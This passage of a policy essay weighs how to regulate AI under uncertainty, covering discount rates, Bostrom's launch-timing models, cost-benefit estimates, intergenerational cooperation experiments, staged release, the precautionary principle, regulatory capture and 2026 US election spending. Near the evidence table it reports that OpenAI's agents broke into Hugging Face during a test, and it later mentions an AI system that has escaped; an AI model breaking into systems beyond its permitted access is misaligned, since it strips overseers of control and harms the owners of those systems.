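Pure time preference, by contrast, means caring less about a harm simply because it comes later. At a rate of 3% a year, one death today would matter as much as 369 deaths 200 years from now. Many philosophers find this indefensible, and Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject it.

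Its defenders reply that people prefer to have good things sooner, and that a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. They add that if every later generation counted equally, the present one might have to sacrifice almost everything for its successors. The first argument is weaker, because a smoker may decide to care less about his own lungs at the age of 70, but that gives him no right to care less about a stranger's. The worry about sacrifice is reasonable, but we could address it directly by limiting what one generation must give up.

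Nobody knows what interest or growth rates will be over two centuries, and simply averaging the possible discount rates would be a mistake. If 1% and 3% are equally likely to be the right rate, the average of the two values in the table is about $70 billion. A single rate of 1.3% would give the same answer, while the average rate of 2% gives only $19 billion. The economist Martin Weitzman used this kind of reasoning in 1998 to argue for low rates in the distant future.

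### Future people can lose from rules too

A low discount rate gives more weight to the distant costs of regulation as well as its distant benefits, so it does not automatically favour strict rules. If a rule permanently lowered economic growth from 2% a year to 1.9%, people would be 18% poorer after 200 years, whereas a one-year delay in growth would leave them only about 2% poorer. Future people could also miss out on medicines that nobody developed, or live under an enforcement agency that had outlasted its purpose. The non-identity problem applies here too, because a bad rule would change who was born, and the people it made poorer could not say they would have been better off without it.

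In 2003, Bostrom estimated how many potential lives would be lost by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that a technologically advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each of the ten trillion stars in our part of the universe. Each century of delay would then lose 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion every second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

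Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to count against any rule that slows technology down. Policies might delay progress by years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. If the good future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, which would be as bad as raising the risk of never reaching it by one percentage point. Bostrom therefore judged that a one-point reduction in that risk was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

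The argument needs something like the total view, on which lives that never begin count as losses. Bostrom recognised that someone who cared only about existing people would have more reason to hurry, because fast progress might save them from dying of old age. He took up that view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

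In the paper's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. Launching superintelligence immediately therefore raises life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below about 97%.

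Waiting may be better still. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth every year. Bostrom's formula then puts the best launch date about nine years away, when the risk is still 19%. One more year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived the launch.

If we use the same starting risk and rate of progress but add the billion-year future from Bostrom's earlier paper, the best wait becomes about 170 years, by which time the risk has fallen to around one in 100 million. That assumes no other disaster could destroy humanity in the meantime. If one has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, and safe superintelligence would prevent it, the best wait falls to about 38 years, with a risk just under 1% at launch. So future people would probably want AI to develop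 more slowly than a purely selfish living person would, but they would not want to wait forever.

Bostrom says that the 2026 paper does not by itself support any particular policy. In many of the cases he models, it would be best to develop the technology quickly and then, before full release, pause for months or a few years, during which researchers could test the finished system. He also says a pause could backfire, for instance if work moved to less scrupulous developers or secret programmes, or if a temporary ban became permanent. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

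Life expectancy is also a narrow measure of what living people want. Bostrom acknowledges that a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and that people may care about generations that do not exist yet. He adds that the young may want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake.

### The living may have enough at stake

Shulman and Thornley think governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without settling what we owe to future people. They consider US programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the programmes would lower by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people over that decade.

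Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people in the world. Among 330 million Americans, the lower risk would save about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7%, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans who are already alive. The programmes would therefore be worth their cost even if foreigners and future people counted for nothing.

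The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the hardest to check. Shulman and Thornley regard it as cautious and think 0.5 is more likely, but nobody can test either number against a record of past catastrophes. Most of the money would go to public services, such as vaccine research and monitoring sewage for new diseases, but they allow up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. On their figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000.

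A mandatory safety rule imposes different burdens. Developers must pay to comply, and their customers may have to wait for useful products. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures for diseases. But a rule that cost Americans $400 billion in total and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would still pass the same test, whatever we think about future people.

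Shulman and Thornley believe this approach would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as a policy that put future generations first. Putting future generations first might require large cuts to pensions and medical care to pay for things like underground refuges, and voters would soon reject it. Their claim seems right for catastrophes that could happen in the next few decades. But their approach offers much less protection against the poisoned soil, which would harm nobody now alive. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund such protection if people who care about the distant future can persuade others to pay for it.

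### What people leave for others in experiments

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested how much people will give up for strangers who come after them. Each group of five shared a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

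When people chose for themselves, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or fewer. Even so, of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four still had a full pool, falling to two by the third group and none by the fourth. If three members take 10 units each and the other two take 20 each, the total is 70, so a greedy minority can ruin the pool for everyone who comes later.

In another 20 games, each member voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median (middle) vote. With three votes for 10 and two for 20, the median is 10 and the pool survives. All 20 pools lasted to the end. The share choosing 10 or fewer also rose to 88%, perhaps because voting reassured people who were willing to hold back if others did the same.

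Voting failed when it bound only three of the five members and left the other two free to take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used their players' decisions to simulate games lasting 15 generations. About 84% of the pools survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three. This supports a common rule over voluntary commitments that some companies can ignore, although the vote protected the pool only when most voters were considerate, since a selfish majority would have voted to empty it.

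The experiment posed an easier problem than AI does. Its players, whom Evonomics describes as short-term workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, knew exactly how much they could take without doing damage, and a vote cost them only a small payment. With AI, the danger point is unknown, as it was when cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tried giving later groups a representative. They put 180 Japanese students into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains of five. Each group discussed for up to ten minutes which of two amounts of money to take. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger amount reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group, while taking the smaller amount left them unchanged. In some chains, one member of each group had to negotiate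 on behalf of the groups that would follow.

Groups with a spokesman chose the option that preserved the money for later groups more often (21 of 35, or 60%) than groups without one (7 of 25, or 28%). The spokesmen also seem to have persuaded their partners. Just over half of the other members of their groups ended up favouring this option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a spokesman.

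However, the 60 decisions were not independent, because they came from only 12 chains and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. One chain chose the sustainable option five times in a row and another never did. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt unusual pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. One person in a group of three has far more influence than one official among thousands, and the students could see the people in the waiting room for whom they were leaving money.

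People also treat some groups of future people better than others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two larger studies of the same kind of dilemma, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. Participants made more sacrifices when the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and chose more selfishly when they would go to outsiders. The second study found this pattern between Japan and China. A national vote on AI may therefore neglect future people in other countries, even if voters care about their own descendants.

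### Who checks the spokesman?

Wales has an official with much the same job as Kamijo's spokesmen. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to defend future people's ability to meet their needs. The commissioner can examine how a public body makes its decisions and recommend changes. The body must publish a response, giving its reasons if it does not follow the advice, but the commissioner cannot veto a decision or impose a fine.

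The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so we do not know how much her objections mattered. Her successors would have less influence over a frontier developer, because the act applies only to public bodies. A commissioner could question a Welsh health board about an AI tool it was buying, but could not make the developer test the underlying model.

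Stronger offices have not lasted well. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could delay a bill by demanding time to examine it. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the post. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then in 2012 reduced the post to a deputy in its general ombudsman's office. Future people cannot vote to defend their representatives, so politicians risk little by removing an inconvenient one.

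Future people also cannot dismiss a representative who serves them badly. A commissioner for people in 2226 will never hear from them, whereas a client can sack her lawyer and a child can eventually complain about a guardian. In Kamijo's experiment, 10 of the 33 spokesmen whose final opinion was clear favoured the option that took money from the people they represented. They shared in whatever their group took, so they had a financial reason to switch sides, as would a commissioner who hoped to work for an AI company later.

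An honest commissioner might still be wrong about what future people need. One commissioner might support a ten-year delay in releasing a powerful model because it would lower the risk of extinction, while another might oppose it because it would slow medical progress and prolong the danger from engineered diseases. Either commissioner, or a lobbyist, could sincerely claim to speak for the same future people.

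This is a good reason to give such officials a right to information and to a public reply, but not a veto. A mistaken veto could block a useful technology for years, whereas a mistaken objection does little damage if the government only has to answer it. Officials should also have to publish the forecasts behind their advice so that their successors can check the forecasts' accuracy. For a major decision on AI, a legislature could appoint two spokesmen, one to argue for caution and the other for speed, to make it harder for one person's politics to pass for the wishes of future people.

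## How should rule-makers act when the size of the harm is unknown?

Officials usually compare a rule's cost with its expected benefit, the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. But nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much harm it would do, so an advocate of caution and an advocate of speed arguing before a legislature would soon disagree about the numbers.

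Suppose a rule costs $50 billion and would halve the chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. If the chance without the rule is 10%, the rule prevents $500 billion of harm on average, ten times its cost. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents $5 billion, a tenth of its cost. The rule breaks even at 1%.

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ by a factor of 100 or more, and averaging them does not settle whether a rule is justified, because the result depends on the type of average. Suppose a rule breaks even when the risk is 1%. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, so the rule is easily justified. But some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. That gives 1%, so the rule only breaks even. With no record of past AI catastrophes, nobody can show which method is more accurate, and a company or campaigner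 can choose the one that gives the answer they want.

The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. An official who puts the risk at 3% and one who puts it at 30% can both support this rule. If officials' estimates fall on opposite sides of 1%, they can ask whether the decision could wait until they know more.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose launching an AI system now has a 90% chance of a $10 billion gain and a 10% chance of an irreversible $60 billion loss. The launch is worth $9 billion − $6 billion = $3 billion on average, so launching now is better than never launching.

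The developer could instead wait a year, at a cost of 1. If it learns during that year whether the system is dangerous, it will launch only if the system is safe, and waiting is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If it learns nothing, it will launch anyway, and waiting is worth 3 − 1 = 2. If the probability of learning the truth is p, waiting is worth 2 + 6p on average. This is more than the 3 from launching now whenever p is greater than one in six.

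Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to building on wild land. Preserving a valley this year leaves open the choice to dam it next year, whereas building the dam destroys the valley permanently. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value and the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the example above uses only averages.

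The argument depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If p is zero, waiting loses 1 and gains nothing. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 5, launching immediately would be worth 8.5, which beats waiting even when a year's delay is certain to reveal the truth. Waiting is better only if the loss before withdrawal is more than 10.

### A case for adopting AI slowly

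Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector, such as medicine or banking, can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage it will do.

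In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the sectors that have adopted the technology unable to stop using it. The chance that a disaster is coming falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Sectors should therefore adopt slowly at first and faster later, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

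If the old technology improves by 2% a year, it is best to take about 40 years to fully adopt a new one that improves by 2.6%, and almost 60 years for one that improves by 3.8%. The faster technology calls for more caution because the damage it could do also grows faster. Its greatest benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. This holds when a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. With smaller damages, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

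These long delays depend partly on the assumption that the new technologies start out only as productive as the old one, so little is lost by waiting. Nobody gains by switching on the first day, and after 20 years the slower of the two new technologies is only 13% better than the old one. If it had started out 50% better, about 12% of sectors would adopt it immediately under the same formula, and all would within about 30 years.

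Without regulation, firms in the model adopt too early because they ignore part of the damage. If a firm bears only the square root of the social damage, for example, it treats a loss of four times its output as a loss of twice its output. Under this assumption, full adoption takes about 30 years instead of 43 for the slower technology, and 40 instead of 59 for the faster one.

Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on AI would delay adoption in every sector but could not change which sector adopts it first. The government could change the order by taxing each sector differently, which requires detailed knowledge of the damage, or by barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

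### What if people learn about harm only by using AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about wild land, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. But some harms of a chatbot may become visible only after millions of people have talked to it.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises with the number of users. Suppose a system brings benefits of 10 a year but does 60 a year of damage if it is dangerous, and there is a 25% chance that it is. In the first year it loses 5 on average. By the end of that year everyone knows whether it is dangerous, and the government withdraws it if so. The second year is worth 7.5 on average, so launching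 is worth 2.5 overall. A rule that delayed the launch until the system seemed safe would not help, because without users nobody would learn whether it was dangerous.

If the government cannot withdraw the system, a partial release may be best. If there is a 15% chance of danger and anyone who starts using the system is stuck with it, releasing it to everyone at once is worth 2 over the two years, while releasing it to half the users first is worth about 3.4. The smaller release has only a 50% chance of revealing any danger that exists, but if it does, the other half are never exposed.

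Gans made a similar case to general readers in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which favours small experiments, run while people can still limit the damage, over a pause. This is good advice for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical answers or emotional dependence, but not for a model that could help one criminal start a pandemic, since he might be among the first thousand users. A company also cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, though it can withdraw one that runs on its own computers.

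### Why officials might test before they approve

Developers and the public may both be uncertain about a danger and still disagree about it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and ask which policy works best.

The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everybody, to nobody or to a limited number of people as a test. The test may produce evidence about the harm, though some uncertainty always remains. In the second, the developer either sells the system to everyone or withdraws it. Strangers suffer more harm as the number of users rises, and the developer counts only its own small share of that harm.

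Full liability would solve the problem if everyone held the same beliefs, but it fails when the developer is too optimistic. Suppose a system would earn $100 million, society expects it to do $150 million of harm, and the developer expects only $60 million. The developer expects a profit of $40 million after paying all damages, so it releases the system. A developer that also lacks the assets to pay full damages has even less reason to hold back.

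A tax of $150 million, charged in advance and based on society's estimate, would stop the release but would not correct the size of the test. The optimistic developer thinks the test will probably lead to a profitable launch, so it values the information more than society does and tests on too many people. If the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer that sees twice as much benefit relative to the cost may test on four times as many people. To correct this with a tax, officials would need to know what the developer privately believes, and the developer would pretend to be more worried than it was to pay less.

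The best policy in the model has two steps. Officials first allow immediate release if the expected harm is low; otherwise, they require a test and limit its size. After seeing the test results, they approve the system or order its withdrawal. They do not need to know the developer's beliefs. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would work just as well, but in practice it would be the same as a limit enforced by a fine.

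Regulators already use versions of this policy. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on small groups of customers under supervision, and more than 50 financial regulators have set up similar schemes. Several governments have also tested driverless cars in limited areas before wider use.

The model judges every outcome by society's beliefs, which favours regulators. If the developer's optimism is correct, the same policy blocks a good product. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that dominant firms may shape the rules, that external harm is hard to measure, and that compliance costs could stifle innovation. Their model also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm completely, which is reasonable for a faulty financial product but not for an AI system that has already escaped.

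### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Even people who agree about the danger may disagree about how much of it to accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. He calculates that Americans value a year of life at about six times an average person's annual consumption. A 1% risk of extinction from running the AI for another year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI is still worth running because it adds 10%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, so it is best never to start.

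At a yearly risk of 1%, people should stop once they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. When they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures this with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

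When γ is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a 4% total risk of extinction.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start instead of a yearly risk. The table shows the largest risk worth taking when the alternative is a world without AI in which incomes grow by 2% a year.

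| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite income immediately | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble, because extra money soon adds little to people's lives. Longer lives can justify a larger gamble, because extra years do not lose their value in the same way, and both the danger and the benefit are then measured in years of life. In the model, an AI that halved the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

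Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite income and γ at 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect the death rate, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The increase comes largely from counting the extra people alive because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die.

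In Jones's first model, people on low incomes would accept more risk than rich people because extra money does more for them. A strict rule written by wealthy countries might therefore block a risk that a poor farmer would want to take. That doesn't entitle a developer to take the risk on the farmer's behalf, especially if the farmer will receive little of the resulting wealth.

In the models, people must either accept the AI at its present level of risk or give it up. They cannot delay it, which was the most important choice in the earlier launch example. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. An online extension of his paper, also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option to pause. An August 2025 update reported a coding error in the extension's original results. With the code corrected, pausing was best in some cases.

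### How much should a country spend on safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. A 1% chance of death is a larger risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person each year.

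How much to spend also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and safety work could at most halve it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the avoidable risk. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Like Shulman and Thornley's estimate for US catastrophe programmes, this calculation counts only people already alive.

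However, the best amount to spend on safety would be zero if the spending were only a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk were 0.1%. Jones ran ten million simulations that varied the risk from 0% to 2%, along with the other uncertain numbers. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the remaining third.

The 8.1% is not quite a recommended budget, because each simulation finds the best spending for someone who already knows the true risk and how much the spending will reduce it. A government must choose one budget without knowing either. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. But his results make a strong case for finding out whether safety research works, since the best budget could be very large or zero depending on the answer.

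### Should the worst case decide?

In Jones's main simulations the risk never exceeds 2%, and in a more pessimistic set it never exceeds 10%. The economist Martin Weitzman worried about calculations that exclude extreme possibilities in this way. He argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that the worst outcomes could dominate the analysis, however unlikely they are.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of one costing $10 trillion, a 0.01% chance of one costing $100 trillion, and so on. Each adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as we add larger disasters. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in harm, the total would never exceed about $11.1 billion. Statisticians say the first set of risks has a fat tail, because the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

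Weitzman thought our ignorance creates fat tails. When we have only a few observations, we can't rule out that outcomes vary far more than they have so far. He combined this with a common assumption that the harm from losing a dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Expected harm then becomes infinite, and society should apparently pay almost anything to reduce it.

Another economist, William Nordhaus, objected that this reasoning would require us to give up nearly all our income to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction. It would also require us to do this for asteroids, engineered viruses and AI all at once, which is impossible. Weitzman accepted that the loss needs an upper limit but found that the answer depends heavily on where we set it.

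One possible limit on spending is the value of the lives of everyone alive. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth $80 billion, and lowering it by one in a billion is worth $80 million. Adding the lives that Bostrom thinks could exist in the distant future raises the limit so high that it hardly restrains spending. Weitzman's argument gives officials a good reason not to ignore unlikely catastrophes, but they can't use it to decide when to stop spending.

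### Better safe than sorry?

Some laws and treaties avoid these calculations with a precautionary principle. Weak versions mean only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. For example, the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people would disagree with that, but it doesn't help rule-makers decide which measures are worth their cost.

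Strong versions of the precautionary principle prohibit an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence takes a similar approach to superintelligent AI.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might do serious harm, forbids regulation too. Banning a pesticide may let malaria spread, and delaying a drug may kill patients who needed it. Someone who wants to ban a powerful AI system would have to show that the ban is safe. But the ban might prevent the discovery of a vaccine or give a less careful country the lead, so the principle would forbid both allowing the system and banning it.

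One reply is to apply the principle only to catastrophes, and to compare the worst result of acting with the worst result of not acting. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm. On this view, human extinction outweighs a delay of several years in medical research. But the comparison is less clear if the delay might leave the world defenceless against a deadly pandemic.

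The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that we should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about what we could gain beyond the safe option, and the alternatives include outcomes we cannot accept. A slightly better chatbot that might help terrorists build a weapon seems to meet these conditions. An AI that might cure cancer does not meet the second, because a dying patient cares a great deal about the possible gain.

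The philosopher Daniel Steel replied to Sunstein with a requirement of consistency. Officials should not impose a precaution if the standard of evidence they used to justify it would also justify rejecting it. If a speculative story about runaway AI is enough to ban a model, an equally speculative story about the ban causing a war is enough to reject the ban. Officials must therefore demand better evidence for more dangerous precautions, which brings back much of the weighing that a strong precautionary principle was supposed to avoid.

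### Matching the rule to the evidence

Officials need less evidence to justify a reporting duty than a ban, because a reporting duty costs far less. The table shows the smallest chance of catastrophe that would justify each of four kinds of rule, valuing each life at $10 million. The costs and the effects on risk are invented.

| Rule | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Chance needed if a million people would die | Chance needed if 800 million would die |
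|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting dangers and accidents | $1 million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 80 million |
| Testing before release | $50 million | 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 16 million |
| Staged release | $5 billion | 25% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Temporary ban | $500 billion | 50% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8,000 |

The last column uses 800 million deaths, the number that defined a catastrophe in the forecasting tournaments, where estimates of its probability ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. On these costs, even the least worried forecasters should support reporting, testing and staged release. Forecasters would disagree about the ban, because a probability of 0.01% is too low to justify it.

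A ban might also cost far more than $500 billion. If AI could raise growth from 2% to 10%, as Jones imagines, a year's delay would cost the United States more than $2 trillion in the first year alone. The last figure in the table would then rise to about 1 in 1,800.

When nobody knows how large the danger is, reporting and testing rules are the easiest to justify because they produce the information needed to find out. In the launch example, they might raise p above one in six. Testing also needs limits, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

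Uncertainty alone does not justify a staged release. Officials must also have reason to think that a small release would reveal the danger and that the developer could still withdraw the system. Both conditions could plausibly hold for a companion chatbot that may make some users dependent on it, but not for downloadable weights, which must therefore be tested before any release.

A ban needs credible evidence of an irreversible catastrophe and some way of learning more while the ban lasts. Gans recommends policies to ensure that research takes place during a delay. A law could therefore fund that research, list the test results that would end the ban early, and require a new vote to extend it after two years. If nobody had learned anything by then, supporters of an extension would have to explain why they expected a third year to be different.

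## Would governments protect people who lack bargaining power?

A market failure justifies a rule only if the government that writes and enforces the rule would do better than the market. Legislators may not choose a well-designed safety test, even if it would be worth its cost, because they want to be re-elected and hear more from some groups than from others. They may be able to ignore the same people that AI developers can ignore.

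### Why weak bargainers may also be weak in politics

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $400 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. Its total benefit would be $3 billion and its total cost $2 billion. Suppose also that $10 million of lobbying, for or against, changes the chance that the rule passes by five percentage points. A developer that spends $10 million opposing the rule would save $20 million on average, so it will lobby even if its competitors contribute nothing. A citizen who spent $10 million supporting the rule would gain 50 cents on average.

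The same free riding kept the 300 million people from paying a developer to stop. Handing the problem to a legislature doesn't remove it.

Elections help people who lack bargaining power, because voting takes little money or effort and a poor person's vote counts as much as a billionaire's. But voters choose between candidates who take positions on dozens of subjects, and a single vote almost never decides the result, so few people have a reason to study AI policy. A legislator can disappoint most voters on a subject with little risk of losing office if hardly any of them consider it their top priority.

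Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or can offer members benefits that outsiders don't get, such as a trade union's legal help. People exposed to AI risk have no such union. A rich patron may speak for them, but may want different things from them.

### Who might capture the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves and shape it to their advantage, for example to keep out competitors. Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that these industries have unlikely allies. In his example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to support the bans too, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were closed.

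R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, sees a similar alliance in AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, and that people in the industry may share their concerns, but expects the rules to favour the large companies anyway. It suggests that competition gives companies a motive to support regulation. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices for AI models have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies under this much pressure might welcome a rule that hurts their rivals more than it hurts them.

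Suppose complying with a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 25% for a start-up with sales of $20 million. The start-up may close or sell itself to the larger company, and customers may then pay more. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, though the large ones would lobby over who counts as small. An exemption would also be hard to justify for a small company that trained a model as dangerous as those of the leading developers.

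People who lose when rules slow progress are also badly organised. Patients who die while safety tests delay an AI-designed drug will probably never learn that it could have saved them, so they can't lobby for speed any better than outsiders can lobby for caution. If an official approves a dangerous product, its victims will be on the news, but the victims of a delay are hard to identify. Critics of drug regulators have long argued that this difference makes regulators too cautious.

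Regulators also know less than the companies they supervise. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $6 billion (Clark and Hadfield, 2020, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*). Officials who rely on developers to explain the models may adopt definitions that suit those developers. R Street fears that the definitions will push costs onto companies that had no part in the discussion.

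R Street gives good reasons why large developers might want to capture safety rules, but no example of an AI safety rule that one has used against its rivals. Stigler's argument also implies that a small, rich group can use the same advantages to block or weaken a rule that would protect the public. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule can leave a product less safe than no rule would.

### What the campaign money bought

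In the 2026 US congressional elections, AI money supported both sides. The table shows the two main funding networks, using totals from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
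| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the success rates do not show which network spent its money better. The bigger spender also did not always win. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, while an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a summary of reporting by CNBC. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

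It would be odd for OpenAI's president to pay for a campaign against safety rules if those rules mainly protected the leading developers. Anthropic's donations fit Yandle's story better. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology might make the same donations, so we can't infer its motive from them. A better test would be whether the rules Anthropic supports would bind it as tightly as they would bind a newcomer.

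Much of the money spent arguing the outsiders' side came from a company that exposes them to risk. Whatever its motive, the company could stop giving at any time. Donors on the other side have already stopped. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected.

Opponents of a federal bill also need less influence than its supporters. The bill must pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate and survive any presidential veto, and opponents can stop it at any one of these points.

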